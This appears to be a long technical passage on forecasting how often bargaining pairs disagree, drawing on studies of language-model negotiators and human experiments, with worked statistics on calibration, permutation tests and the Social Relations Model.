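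Of the four models, only GPT-4.1-nano adjusted its firmness to its position when the prompt included details of the house. On a rigidity index from 0 to 1, it scored 0.71 when its position was strong and 0.54 when it was weak. Without those details the pattern reversed, with scores of 0.24 in a strong position and 0.74 in a weak one. So even this model might yield to a strong counterpart under one prompt and resist it under another. Stronger models may behave differently.

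*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes knowing what the other side wants from using that knowledge. Two copies of the Qwen3-235B model negotiated ten terms of a car sale, including price, delivery date and warranty. In some conditions, one or both copies received a ranked list of the other side's priorities. Each condition had 100 negotiations.

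The informed agents identified the other side's priorities early in their reasoning and moved their offers towards them, but did not reliably ask for anything in return. Compared with negotiations where neither side had the list, buyers did better and sellers did worse in every condition, most of all when only the seller had it. The first price either side mentioned predicted the final deal much better than the agents' priorities did. Cosentino and colleagues then required the agents to plan an explicit trade before each offer, which made single offers look more strategic but did not make the final deals more efficient.

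A seller that accommodates the buyer in this way resembles R facing a hard counterpart. If the information also lowers the seller's minimum, a forecast of disagreement based on tests without that information will be too high. This is only an inference, because a car deal with ten terms gives the seller many ways to please the buyer while giving up little, whereas in the demand game every unit one side gains is unavailable to the other.

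### Whether the counterpart is a person or an AI

The simplest description of a counterpart is a label, such as "human" or "AI". There is good evidence that this label alone can change what people demand. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) had 2,234 people divide 12 points in groups of three over ten rounds. Any two players could settle without the third. The screen labelled each opponent Human or AI, but every player was a person, so only the label differed.

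Players labelled Human who faced one opponent of each kind offered, on average, 3.33 points to the Human and 2.39 to the AI in their first proposals. This gap partly reflects a choice between two possible partners. Comparing groups in which both opponents had the same label is closer to ordinary bargaining. In that comparison, each AI opponent received about 0.49 points less than each Human opponent, which left the proposer with roughly one extra point, or 8 percent of the pie.

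The gap in offers showed little sign of closing over the ten rounds, and telling players that the AI acted for a person made little difference to the gap in earnings. The difference in demands was less clear in the deals that two players eventually reached. A player kept an average of 5.37 points with an AI partner and 5.26 with a Human one, and Godazgar and colleagues could not rule out chance as the explanation for this difference. These results don't give a disagreement rate for two-player bargaining, because in a three-player game a player who asks for too much may be left out of a deal between the other two.

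The ultimatum game is a closer match for two players. The proposer's demand is the share it keeps, and the responder's demand is the smallest share it will accept rather than leave both with nothing. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) ran this game online with nearly 3,000 people, and ChatGPT made some of their decisions for them. Proposers offered an average of 4.81 out of 10 when a person would respond and 4.53 when ChatGPT would. Human responders wanted at least 4.12 from a person and 4.17 from ChatGPT.

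On a pie of 100, the proposer's average demand rose from 51.9 against a person to 54.7 against ChatGPT, and the responder's rose from 41.2 to 41.7. Both changes make disagreement more likely, although the averages aren't enough to tell by how much. A forecast based on how people treat other people would therefore tend to underestimate disagreement when people bargain with an AI. This applies only when people know they face an AI, because participants who didn't know whether they faced a person or ChatGPT behaved much as they did towards people.

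People's sense of fairness may explain part of this. In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (Niszczota and Antoniou, 2026), 2,658 people in Britain and the United States judged decisions in such games. They considered it more appropriate to reject an offer from a language model than the same offer from a person.

In *Ultimatum Bargaining*, Ozkes, Hanaki and colleagues report that people generally treated human and algorithmic opponents alike, though they gave up more money when a person would benefit from the algorithm's earnings. *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* tested 1,152 people in games with communication, where each player gains by exploiting the other's cooperation. They cooperated with fair AI agents about as often as with other people, but less often with selfish or unconditionally cooperative ones. A forecaster should therefore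 measure the size of the effect of a "human" or "AI" label rather than apply a fixed correction.

A response to a label can also rest on a mistaken belief. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (Barak and Costa-Gomes, 2025), 72 students played a game won by the player whose number was closest to two thirds of the average. Players who expect more sophisticated opponents should choose lower numbers. The students chose 29 on average against other students and 23 against ChatGPT and Claude, but both models, in versions that are now very old, chose 50. In the demand game, two agents with similar mistaken beliefs about each other could behave like two copies of R, each asking for 60 because it expects the other to accept 40.

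There is less evidence on whether language models bargain differently with people than with other models. *How does AI distribute the pie?* (Araujo and Uhlig, 2026) found that models proposing in the ultimatum game give up a large share of the total payoff, and an even larger share when the responder is human. This suggests that an agent's past demands against other models may not predict its demands when it bargains with customers.

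A tester can easily check whether an agent's demands depend on who it thinks the counterpart is. *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (2025) uses the same two-thirds guessing game in every prompt and changes only the words that identify the opponents, as humans in one version and as other AI models in another. The same substitution works in a demand game. With 100 independent demands under each label, a gap of more than 19 points between the two recorded curves would be good evidence that the agent responds to the label and needs a separate record for each one.

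## Testing and correcting the forecast

A gap between two recorded curves shows that an agent treats two counterparts differently, but not how large the error in a disagreement forecast will be. To measure that error, a tester has to forecast disagreement for some pairs of agents, let them bargain, and compare the forecasts with the results.

### A fair test

The games used to make a forecast must not include the games used to test it. Suppose 16 agents have all played each other. To forecast disagreement between agents A and B, the tester builds A's record from its games against the other 14 agents, does the same for B, and compares the forecast with the results of the games between A and B. The tester repeats this for all 120 pairs. If A's games against B stayed in A's record, the forecast would look better than it would for two agents that had never met. Those games would make up one fifteenth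 of A's record here, and a third in a group of four.

Any correction with adjustable parameters also needs to be tested on data that weren't used to fit it. Erev, Roth and colleagues (2007), in *Learning and equilibrium as useful approximations*, had people play 40 randomly generated two-player games, fitted several models of behaviour to 30 of them and tested the models on the other 10. The model with the most parameters, five, fitted the 30 games best but predicted the other 10 slightly less well than similar models with two.

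The 120 comparisons are also not independent, since each agent appears in 15 of them and one unusual agent can spoil 15 forecasts. A simple precaution is to leave out each agent in turn and see whether the conclusion changes.

### Scores and baselines

A forecast is calibrated if disagreements happen as often as it predicts. Among games with a forecast of 30 percent, about 30 percent should end in disagreement. A tester who has only a few games per pair can check this by pooling pairs with similar forecasts. Twenty pairs with five games each, for example, supply 100 games. But pooling can hide errors that cancel out. If half of those pairs disagree 10 percent of the time and the other half 50 percent, the group still averages 30 percent.

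The Brier score penalises such errors. It counts each disagreement as 1 and each agreement as 0, subtracts the forecast probability, squares the difference and averages over games, so lower is better. For a pair with forecast $f$ and observed rate $r$, this works out as

$$(f - r)^2 + r(1-r).$$

The second term would remain even if the forecast matched the observed rate exactly.

A Brier score means little without something to compare it with. One baseline gives every pair the same overall rate, taken from pairs outside the test. Another uses only mean demands, predicting certain disagreement if the two means add up to more than the pie and certain agreement if they don't. Here are made-up results for four pairs that each played 100 games:

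| Pair | Observed | Independence forecast | Overall rate | Mean demands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 30% | 30% | 100% |
| 2 | 8% | 10% | 30% | 0% |
| 3 | 50% | 60% | 30% | 100% |
| 4 | 26% | 20% | 30% | 0% |
| Brier score | | 0.1910 | 0.2100 | 0.3700 |

The overall rate is perfectly calibrated here, although it can't tell one pair from another. The independence forecast beats it by what looks like a small margin, but even someone who knew all four observed rates in advance would score 0.1866. *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (2019) proposes dividing the improvement a model achieves by the improvement that was possible:

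$$\frac{0.2100 - 0.1910}{0.2100 - 0.1866} \approx 81\%.$$

How accurate a forecast can be depends on its inputs. The 0.1866 assumes knowledge of each pair's own disagreement rate, which no solo record contains. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) points out that once a model is close to the best its inputs allow, only new measurements will help, not new formulas with the same inputs. For a bargaining forecast, the obvious new measurement is how agents treat particular counterparts.

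Biologists who predict pairings have learned to use a tougher baseline. *Reliable evaluation and learning in multi-input biological association prediction* (Ahmadian, Paoli and Montazeri, 2026) studied programs that predict which drugs act on which proteins. In ordinary tests, a crude rule that used only one side's share of known matches did about as well as a state-of-the-art program. When the test gave every drug and protein roughly equal numbers of matches and non-matches, the crude rule's score fell close to chance, and the program's score also dropped sharply.

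The equivalent rule in bargaining would average A's and B's rates of disagreement with everyone else. This is a fair comparison, because a solo record is supposed to capture general tendencies. But if the independence forecast is no more accurate than this rule, the tester could have recorded only outcomes and ignored the demands.

### Error or noise

If a pair's true disagreement rate is 30 percent, the observed rate has a standard error of under 5 points over 100 games, as in the earlier example of A and B, but about 20 points over five games.

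Five games per pairing, the number in Affonso's tournament, give very little information about any single pair's disagreement rate. If all 120 pairs had a true rate of exactly 30 percent, about 20 pairs would have no disagreements in five games, and about 20 others would disagree in at least three. These chance differences could easily be mistaken for real differences between pairs.

The noise in a single pair's result can't be removed, but its average over many pairs can be subtracted. An unbiased estimate of the noise in each squared gap is $r(1-r)/(n-1)$, where $r$ is the pair's observed disagreement rate and $n$ is the number of games it played. In the table above, the squared gaps between the independence forecast and the observed rates average 0.0044. Subtracting the noise, about 0.0019, leaves 0.0025, which corresponds to a typical error of 5 percentage points. Taking the same noise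 out of the completeness calculation raises completeness from 81 to 88 percent. With only five games per pair, the noise would have been about 0.038, some 15 times the forecast's real squared error, and estimating that error would have taken a great many pairs.

### Reshuffling who met whom

A tester can also use a permutation test to check whether the observed disagreements are compatible with the forecast's assumptions. Holt and Sullivan (2023), in *Permutation tests for experimental data*, recommend this test for small experiments because it needs no assumption about the shape of the distributions. If an agent's demands don't depend on whom it faces or what the other side asks for, then any demand it made in one game could just as easily have come up in another. The tester keeps the schedule of games, randomly reassigns each agent's demands among that agent's own games, and recounts the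 disagreements. Repeating this many times shows the range of counts that chance would produce.

Agent R from the previous section demands 60 from soft counterparts and 40 from hard ones. If it plays four games against a counterpart that always demands 40 and four against H, which always demands 60, it never disagrees with either. R's four 60s can be distributed among the eight games in 70 ways, and each 60 that lands in a game with H causes a disagreement. The average across these arrangements is two disagreements, and only one arrangement has none, so random assignment would produce R's record 1.4 percent of the time.

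The total number of disagreements is a poor test statistic for a whole tournament, because pairs that disagree more than forecast can offset pairs that disagree less. The method works with any statistic, so the tester can instead square the difference between each pair's observed count and its average count across the reshuffles, then add up the squares.

A low probability can come from shared circumstances as well as from responses to the counterpart, so the tester should reshuffle only among games with the same wording, role and stakes. Holt and Sullivan illustrate this with an experiment on price bubbles, in which some markets ran for 25 periods and others for 15, and each had either only men or only women. Reshuffling market lengths separately among the men's and the women's markets gave 627,264 arrangements. Of these, 6,259, or about 1 percent, had a gap between long and short markets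 at least as large as the real one. Testing each sex separately gave weaker results of 12 and 2.8 percent. A single restricted reshuffle therefore makes better use of small groups than a separate test for each situation.

An even narrower reshuffle, only among A's games against B, preserves how A treats B and breaks only the link between their demands from game to game. If a discrepancy appears with the wide reshuffle but not with the narrow one, the agents are probably responding to their counterparts. This happens with R, whose demands against H are all the same.

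In the tournament reported in *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* (Sadab, Hasnain and colleagues, 2026), one language-model agent asks another for money, pleading either for one named person or for a group. The two appeals raised about the same amount on average, but that average could hide differences between askers, with some doing better with one appeal and some with the other. Sadab, Hasnain and colleagues checked for this by randomly relabelling the games. The effect of the appeal varied across askers by \$7.75 in the actual games and \$7.68 in the relabelled ones, so they found no sign of such differences.

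With enough games, a test like this will reject almost any forecast, so the size of the error matters more to a forecaster than proof that there is one. Erev and colleagues recall an old dispute over whether people play equilibrium strategies, in which one side replied that showing a theory is inexact doesn't show that it is far off.

### General tendencies and pair effects

Psychologists measure that size with the Social Relations Model, which David Kenny set out in a 1994 book on how people perceive each other. It splits what one person does towards another into general tendencies, something specific to the two of them, and noise. Applied to demands, the amount that agent $i$ asks for from agent $j$ in game $k$ is

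$$y_{ijk} = \mu + a_i + b_j + g_{ij} + e_{ijk}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $a_i$ is how much more than average agent $i$ asks for, $b_j$ is how much more than average others ask for when they face $j$, $g_{ij}$ is the pair effect, and $e_{ijk}$ is noise. *Additive and multiplicative effects network models* (2018) describes $a_i$ and $b_j$ as the row and column effects of a table with a row and a column for each agent.

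Suppose the average demand is 50, A usually asks for 4 more, and agents generally ask for 3 less when they face B. The model predicts that A will ask B for 51. If A asks B for 57 on average, the remaining 6 is the pair effect plus noise.

Estimating these terms requires each agent to meet several others. *The Social Relations Model* (Back and Kenny, 2010) describes two suitable designs. In a round robin, every agent meets every other agent. In a block design, every member of one group meets every member of another, which would suit a market where some agents only buy and others only sell.

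One game per pair can't separate the pair effect from noise. Imagine 100 pairs that each play once, with 30 disagreements. Perhaps every pair has a 30 percent chance of disagreeing, or perhaps 30 pairs always disagree and 70 never do. A second game for each pair shows the difference:

| Disagreements in two games | All pairs at 30% | 30 pairs always, 70 never |
|---|---|---|
| none | about 49 pairs | 70 pairs |
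| one | about 42 pairs | no pairs |
| two | about 9 pairs | 30 pairs |

Repeated games make it possible to separate pair effects from noise, because only pair effects recur from game to game. In Back and Kenny's summary of earlier research on people, 38 percent of the variance in how much people liked each other was specific to the pair and 32 percent was error. For behaviour, without repeats to separate the two, only their combined share of 67 percent was available. Sadab and colleagues had each asker meet each holder of the money four or six times, so they could estimate the pair effect separately, and it accounted for 3 percent of the variance.

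A small group of agents also exaggerates the differences in general tendency, because each agent's average keeps some of its pair effects. Kenny's *Mathematics of the SRM* gives an example with six people whose estimated tendencies have a variance of 1.772. Analysing the same data in groups of five raises the variance to 1.894, and in groups of four to 2.112. Subtracting a correction based on the pair effects gives 1.306 for every group size. Solo records from a small tournament may therefore make agents look more different than they will be against new counterparts.

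Large pair effects limit the accuracy of any forecast based on solo records. If pair effects typically move disagreement rates 15 percentage points away from what the two solo records imply, the forecast will typically be off by about 15 points, and recording more solo demands won't reduce that error.

A small pair effect doesn't prove that agents ignore their counterparts, because an agent's general tendency already includes its average response to others. If A lowers its demand by 10 whenever a counterpart sounds aggressive, and every agent on the panel sounds aggressive, A's record will look like that of a modest agent. If every agent gives way to H by the same amount, the model's estimate for H will include that amount and the pair effect will be zero. The forecast could then fail badly with a polite panel, or with two agents that had met only counterparts who gave way easily.

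Applying the model directly to disagreement rates can also produce false pair effects. For example, if two of four rigid agents always demand 60 and the other two always demand 40, only the two that demand 60 ever disagree, and the independence forecast is right for all six pairs. But the best fit that only adds the agents' general tendencies gives 67 percent for the two high demanders, 17 percent for each mixed pair and an impossible −33 percent for the two low demanders. The remaining gaps, up to 33 points, would be mistaken for pair effects. Applying the model to demands, or to the gap between the observed rate and the forecast, is safer. *Dyadic Reciprocity as a Function of Covariates* (2020) offers a version for proportions, which at least keeps the fitted rates between 0 and 100 percent.

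Each pair of agents has two pair effects in demands, A's towards B and B's towards A, and the correlation between them affects the disagreement forecast. If each effect has a standard deviation of 5 and they are uncorrelated, together they give the pair's total demand a standard deviation of about 7. This falls to about 3 if the correlation is −0.8, where one side tends to yield when the other pushes, and rises to about 9.5 if it is +0.8, where both tend to push or yield together. Large pair effects can therefore add little error to the forecast if they mostly cancel out.

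### Three corrections

The easiest correction is to keep a separate record for each type of counterpart, as described in the previous section, which requires no games with B.

The next correction adds an average shift for each counterpart, the $b_j$ of the Social Relations Model. It requires some games between B and other agents, but still none between B and A. If other agents ask for more when they face B, the forecaster assumes A will too.

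The forecaster should record how often other agents make each demand of B, not just their average demand, because the same average increase can lead to different forecasts. In the example where the records of A and B gave a forecast of 30 percent, suppose other agents ask B for 1 more than usual on average. Adding 1 to all of A's demands turns its 50s into 51s and raises the forecast to 66 percent. But the average increase could also come from agents asking for 60 instead of 50 in one game out of ten, and making that change to A's record gives a forecast of 35 percent. The second change keeps the spikes in the distribution and is more plausible for agents that like round numbers.

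The third correction uses games between A and B themselves. It takes a weighted mean of the forecast and the observed rate, treating the forecast as if it were a certain number of games already played. If the forecast $f$ has the weight of $k$ games and the pair then disagrees in $d$ out of $m$ games, the corrected rate is

$$\frac{kf + d}{k + m}.$$

Suppose we give a forecast of 30 percent the weight of 20 games, so it counts as 6 disagreements in 20 games. If A and B then disagree in 8 of 10 games, the corrected forecast is 14 disagreements in 30 games, or 47 percent.

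The weight shouldn't be a guess. Erev and colleagues define a model's equivalent number of observations as the amount of data that would predict as well as the model does:

$$k = \frac{S^2}{M - S^2}.$$

If each game counts as an observation, $M$ is the forecast's Brier score and $S^2$ is the average variance of individual game outcomes around their own pair's disagreement rate. In the four-pair example, $S^2$ is about 0.1885, so the independence forecast is equivalent to observing about 75 games per pair, the overall rate to about 9, and the mean-demand forecast to about one.

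The difference $M - S^2$ is the forecast's squared error without the noise. For rates near 30 percent, where $S^2$ is about 0.21, this table shows how the typical error determines the weight and what happens to a 30 percent forecast after 8 disagreements in 10 games:

| Typical forecast error | Weight in games | Corrected forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 84 | 35% |
| 10 points | 21 | 46% |
| 20 points | 5 | 63% |

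The weight also depends on how much outcomes vary between games. If only 3 percent of games end in disagreement, for example, the same 10-point error gives a weight of only about 3 games, because outcomes vary so little that a few games are very informative.

Estimates of the weight are unstable because they divide by a small difference. In the first 100 rounds of the experiment by Erev and colleagues, where each observation was a pair of people, a simple learning model scored 0.0329 against a variance of 0.0320, which gave it a weight of about 37 pairs. If its score had been 0.0005 worse, its weight would have been about 24 pairs. The equilibrium prediction had a weight of less than one pair, so observing a single pair was a better guide than the equilibrium prediction.

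Applying the third correction to every pair by the same rule, rather than only to surprising pairs, avoids overreacting to chance results. A pair with a true disagreement rate of 30 percent disagrees in at least 8 games out of 10 only about once in 600 sets of 10 games, but among 120 such pairs there is about a 17 percent chance that at least one will do so. Only games played after the correction can show whether it worked.

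### Predicting an agent's next move

All three corrections adjust a rate or a distribution. A more ambitious approach is to learn from a few games how an agent reacts, then predict each of its moves. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart tried this in *Predicting Decisions of AI Agents from Limited Interaction through Text-Tabular Modeling* (May 2026) with two kinds of game. In bargaining, two agents take turns proposing how to divide a sum, usually with a cost for delay. In negotiation, a buyer and a seller haggle over a price.

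The training data came from a tournament of more than 60,000 games among 13 language models, including the now old GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The test used 4,921 of the games played by 91 other agents, which 34 student teams had built for a competition. All the student agents ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash or Flash-Lite but had different instructions and control programs. For each agent, the predictor was given 0 to 16 complete games as examples and then predicted decisions in the rest. No game was divided between the examples and the games to be predicted, but the same opponent could appear in both.

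The predictor is a general-purpose model for tables. Each row describes one decision, with the rules of the game, the offers so far, a numerical summary of the messages and a marker for the agent that made the decision. Shapira and colleagues added the internal state of a small language model that had read the game so far, but not that model's own guess about the decision. They compared this predictor with the same predictor without the internal state, and with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read the earlier games and predicted the decision directly.

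For predicting whether an agent would accept an offer, they report the AUC, the chance that the system gives a higher score to a random accepted offer than to a random rejected one. Guessing scores 0.5. These are the best results with 16 games:

| | Full system | Table without the internal state | Direct prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 0.831 | 0.791 | 0.770 |
| Negotiation | 0.852 | 0.803 | 0.785 |

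Seeing an agent's own games helped most in bargaining, where the best score rose from 0.67 with no games to 0.83 with 16. Removing the marker that identified the agent's rows lowered the score by about 5 points in bargaining but only about 1 in negotiation. Gemini made its direct predictions without extended reasoning, so more computation might improve them. In a small trial with five agents for each kind of game, reasoning raised Gemini's score in bargaining from 0.733 to 0.806 but lowered it in negotiation from 0.720 to 0.642. The full system still scored higher in both.

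The system also predicted the size of an agent's next offer. When agents bargained over \$10,000, adding the internal state reduced the typical error from \$552 to \$473, or from 5.5 to 4.7 percent of the sum. Adding the internal state made no clear difference in negotiation. An error of nearly 5 percentage points is small for predicting an offer but large near an equal split, where a single point can separate agreement from disagreement.

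Neither result forecasts how often two agents will disagree. The AUC measures only ranking, so a system that halved all its probabilities would keep the same score but be badly calibrated. Forecasting a pair would require simulating both agents move by move until they reached a deal or ran out of rounds, and early errors in the simulation would affect every later move. Shapira and colleagues did not try this. But a simulated agent could respond to its counterpart's offers, so the forecaster would no longer have to assume that an agent will make the same demands of a new counterpart as it did in the past.

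## What experiments with people show

When people play the demand game in experiments, researchers can record each person's demand and how often pairs disagree. Some published results are detailed enough to calculate the independence forecast by hand and compare it with the observed disagreement rate.

### Demands between strangers

Herbst, Konrad and Morath (2015), in *Balance of power and the propensity of conflict*, had pairs of students in Munich divide a prize of 549 points. Pairs who disagreed fought over it. Each player bought units of effort, and their chance of winning was their share of all the effort bought. In one condition the players were almost equally strong. The stronger paid 4 points per unit of effort and the weaker paid 5, so fighting was in theory worth 31 percent of the prize to the stronger player and 20 percent to the weaker. In the other condition they paid 2 and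 7, and the theoretical values were 60 and 5 percent. Each condition had 72 players, who were paired at random within groups of eight in each of 30 rounds, giving 1,080 pairings per condition.

In one version of the experiment, a computer proposed a division and each player accepted or rejected it. Rejecting a share is like demanding more than that share, so the rejection rates give one point on each side's demand curve. If both players rejected the proposal, they fought. If only one did, they fought 90 percent of the time, because the experimenters imposed the proposed division in the other 10 percent. With rejection rates $r_A$ and $r_B$, the independence forecast is

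$$r_A r_B + 0.9\,\bigl[r_A(1-r_B) + r_B(1-r_A)\bigr].$$

| Strengths and proposed split | Stronger side rejects | Weaker side rejects | Forecast | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-equal, 56–44 | 9.1% | 29.7% | 32.8% | 33.6% |
| Unequal, 78–22 | 8.6% | 32.9% | 35.1% | 35.9% |
| Near-equal, 50–50 | 35.1% | 8.3% | 36.7% | 36.8% |

All three forecasts are within a percentage point of the observed rate. Forecasts made without accounting for the 10 percent rule would have been 2.5 to 3.7 points too high.

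In another version, the players named their own demands, as in Nash's game. They disagreed in 26.9 percent of pairings when their strengths were nearly equal and in 53.2 percent when they were unequal. In both conditions the average demands added up to slightly more than the prize, so a forecast based on averages would have predicted disagreement in every pairing.

The frequency of equal splits provides a partial check on whether the two players' demands are independent. In the near-equal condition, 67 percent of demands were for half the prize (274 or 275 points). If demands were independent, both players would ask for half in at most $0.67^2$, or 45 percent, of pairings, and in fewer if stronger and weaker players asked for half at different rates. Herbst and colleagues observed successful equal splits in 46 percent. The one-percentage-point excess could easily be chance, but it could also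 arise if some groups of eight settled on equal splits and others didn't. In the unequal condition, only 13 percent of demands were for half, so the limit is 1.7 percent of pairings. Fewer than 1 percent achieved an equal split.

The forecast would not have matched the results if the two conditions had been pooled. Across both, 40 percent of demands were for half, which gives a forecast of 16 percent equal splits, but the actual average was about 23 percent.

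If two players each ask for 275 of the 549 points, their demands exceed the total by one point and they disagree. Many of the stronger players in the near-equal condition still asked for 275, which more than doubled their risk of a fight compared with asking for 274.

These forecasts were almost bound to succeed. A computer matched anonymous players at random, so nobody could treat one counterpart differently from another of the same strength. The real pairings were in effect a random sample of all the pairings that recombination counts. The rejection rates also came from the same games as the observed rates, so this isn't a held-out test of the kind described in the previous section. The match confirms the arithmetic, including the treatment of exact splits and special rules, but it can't show whether a person's record would predict how they treat a counterpart they recognised.

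An older experiment suggests that a player's past demands can depend heavily on their previous opponents. In *Focal Points and Bargaining* (Binmore, Swierzbinski and colleagues, 1993), students in groups of 12 first played ten practice games against programs that drifted towards a chosen division. They then played 40 games with each other, with the last demands of all their potential partners on the screen. The prizes were lottery tickets, and the total available depended on how the players divided it. Groups trained on equal amounts began the real games close to 4.1 tickets for each player. Groups trained on another division began close to 8.4 for the first player, about twice as much, and 2.9 for the second.

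Some of the trained demands didn't last. Groups that started by demanding equal amounts moved away from them, and by the end the typical demands in every group were close to an equilibrium of the game. A record of demands from the first real games would therefore have been out of date 40 games later.

### From sealed demands to open bargaining

Most bargainers can make another offer if one fails. Anbarci and Feltovich tested how much this matters by having 88 people play the demand game and another 88 bargain openly over the same £10. In the open version, each pair had two minutes to exchange proposals, but not messages, on a screen, and either player could accept any proposal the other had made.

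Before bargaining, the players earned their fallbacks by translating letters into numbers, at 15 pence per word. One player in each pair had shorter words and so usually earned the higher fallback. The fallbacks averaged about 43 and 26 percent of the pie. Each player saw both fallbacks before making a demand.

Each version produced 220 bargains. Amounts in this table are percentages of the pie:

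| | Sealed demands | Open bargaining |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement | 38.2% | 20.0% |
| Average demand, higher fallback | 56.3 | 56.9 |
| Average demand, lower fallback | 48.3 | 44.6 |
| Average total demanded when pairs failed | about 120 | about 108 |

The last row is calculated from the published averages for all pairs and for pairs that agreed. In open bargaining, a player's demand is the share they accepted or, if the pair failed to agree, the lowest share they had proposed for themselves.

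Using the sealed demands to forecast open bargaining would have given roughly the right average demands, within 4 points, but nearly twice the actual disagreement rate. Open bargaining let people who had asked for too much find out and lower their demands, so far fewer pairs ended up over the limit, and those that did were closer together. The remaining failures are harder to explain as bad guesses, because the pairs that failed were typically about 8 points apart, while agreement was worth about 31 points more than the two fallbacks combined. Lack of time doesn't seem to be the main reason, since two thirds of the people in failed pairs made no proposal in the last 30 seconds.

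Demands also followed bargaining position more closely in open bargaining than in the sealed game. Standard theory predicts that the players will equally split what is left after both receive their fallbacks, so if one fallback is 20 points higher than the other, the two demands should also be 20 points apart. When neither fallback was more than half the pie, the estimated response was 27 percent of the predicted one in the sealed game and 67 percent in open bargaining. In this example, the demands would be about 5 points apart in the sealed game and about 13 in open bargaining.

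Equal splits probably explain much of the weak response to bargaining position. They made up 54 percent of agreements in the sealed game when neither player's fallback was above half, but only 5 percent when one player's was, because an equal split would then have given that player less than the fallback. The response to bargaining position also rose in that case, to 70 percent of the prediction in the sealed game and 82 percent in open bargaining. Sealed demands recorded when an equal split was acceptable to both sides are therefore a poor guide to what the same people would demand when it wasn't.

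People in the sealed game may also have paid too little attention to the other side's fallback. When one player's fallback rose by 10 points, that player asked for about 4 points more, but the counterpart asked for only about 1 point less, so their combined demands rose by about 3. In open bargaining, the two changes were about 3 points each and cancelled out. These estimates are imprecise, and Anbarci and Feltovich could not rule out that the two responses were the same size in both versions.

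### Unequal power and a model with one parameter

Unequal strength doubled the rate of disagreement when the players in Munich chose their own demands, but it made almost no difference when a computer proposed the split. Herbst and colleagues also cite an experiment with turn-taking, in which 144 students bargained over \$10. It found no clear link between unequal power and early agreement. The first player made a demand, and the second could accept it or make a counteroffer for splitting a reduced sum of \$9. The first player then either accepted the counteroffer or fought for the \$9, with a known 20, 40, 60 or 80 percent chance of winning. Fighting cost each side \$2.

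Perfectly rational players would never fight, and the first player would demand \$1, \$3, \$5 or \$7, depending on their chance of winning a fight. Real demands rose with that chance, but less steeply than predicted. About a quarter of the games ended in a fight, whether or not power was equal. Players in a strong position demanded more, and their counterparts became more cautious in response.

The experimenters explained these results with a quantal response model, in which people choose better-paying options more often but not always. Suppose the second player wants to keep $x$ of the \$9 and the first would win a fight with probability $p$. The first player accepts with probability

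$$\frac{e^{\lambda(9-x)}}{e^{\lambda(9-x)} + e^{\lambda(9p-2)}}.$$

The parameter $\lambda$ measures how precisely people respond to payoffs. At zero they choose at random, and as it grows they approach perfect rationality. The best fit for the last five rounds was 1.11. If the first player has a 60 percent chance of winning, a fight is worth \$3.40 to them, so a rational first player would always accept \$4. With the fitted $\lambda$, the predicted chance of acceptance is only 66 percent. A second player who expects this has a reason to offer more. The same method gives probabilities for every earlier move.

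One number, $\lambda$, therefore produces both the demands and the rate of fighting, without a record of anyone's demands as a separate input. The model reproduces the flatter demands but predicts too few fights. It forecast a rate of 21 percent in the first five rounds, when the real rate was close to 30, and 18 percent in the last five, when it was 22. This is a weak result for a model whose parameter came from the same choices it was meant to explain. The model also gives everyone the same $\lambda$, so it can't predict which of two pairs with equal chances of winning is more likely to fight. Solo records are meant to supply that information.

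### Private assessments and impasse

In a lawsuit, each side's private view of the case can serve as a kind of record of that side alone. The economists George Loewenstein and Linda Babcock and their colleagues studied this in a series of experiments that includes *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995). One person played a motorcyclist suing for \$100,000, and another played the car driver being sued. Both read the same 27 pages of testimony from a real Texas case and knew that the other had the same pages. Before negotiating, each wrote down what settlement they thought was fair and guessed how much a judge had awarded after reading the same material.

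Participants' answers to both questions tended to favour their own side, and the size of this bias strongly predicted which negotiations would fail. Since participants recorded their views before they bargained, the negotiation can't have caused the bias.

These assessments can be turned into demands. Suppose going to court costs each side \$5,000. A plaintiff who expects an award of \$50,000 should accept anything above \$45,000, and a defendant who expects \$30,000 should pay up to \$35,000, so no settlement is possible. If the defendant expected \$42,000 instead, they would pay up to \$47,000 and the two could settle. In general, with expected awards $P$ and $D$ and costs of $c$ each, bargainers who care only about money can't settle if

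$$P - D > 2c.$$

A modest gap in beliefs therefore doesn't prevent settlement, but the same gap is more likely to prevent it as going to court gets cheaper. In the experiments, judgments of fairness mattered as well as predictions of the award, which suggests that money isn't the only consideration. *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict* (Thompson and Loewenstein, 1992) had reported a similar bias in a simulated strike, where failing to settle was costly for both sides.

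A later experiment measured both private views and opening proposals, and shows that neither alone is enough to forecast disagreement. Colzani and Santos-Pinto (2021), in *Does Overconfidence Lead to Bargaining Failures?*, gave 190 people an easy or a hard general knowledge quiz. People tend to overrate their performance compared with others on easy quizzes and underrate it on hard ones. Each pair then shared a prize of 39 or 20 Swiss francs, depending on how well the two had done. They learned which of them had the better score, stated what share would be fair, and had ten minutes to agree by exchanging proposals. If they failed, both got nothing.

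| Quiz and prize | Pairs | Total of "fair" shares | Total of opening proposals | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, small prize | 25 | 115 | 124 | 28% |
| Easy, large prize | 22 | 116 | 131 | 0% |
| Hard, small prize | 20 | 106 | 118 | 5% |
| Hard, large prize | 28 | 109 | 118 | 4% |

The totals are averages, as percentages of the prize, and all exceed 100. Treating either the average fair shares or the average opening proposals as demands would therefore forecast failure in every group, but only 9 of the 95 pairs failed. The fair shares rank the quizzes correctly, since the easy quiz produced both larger claims and more failures. But after the easy quiz they were almost the same for small and large prizes, although the failure rates were 28 percent and zero respectively. The opening proposals were worse predictors, because the pairs that started furthest apart all reached agreement.

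Concessions seem to explain the difference. After the easy quiz, people sharing a large prize ended up with an average of 16 points less than they first asked for, compared with 6 points less for those sharing a small prize. Part of this gap arises because Colzani and Santos-Pinto count the concessions of failed pairs as zero. Leaving out those pairs raises the small-prize figure to about 8.5 points, which is still only about half the large-prize figure. Only seven of the small-prize pairs failed after the easy quiz, so their failure rate is uncertain too.

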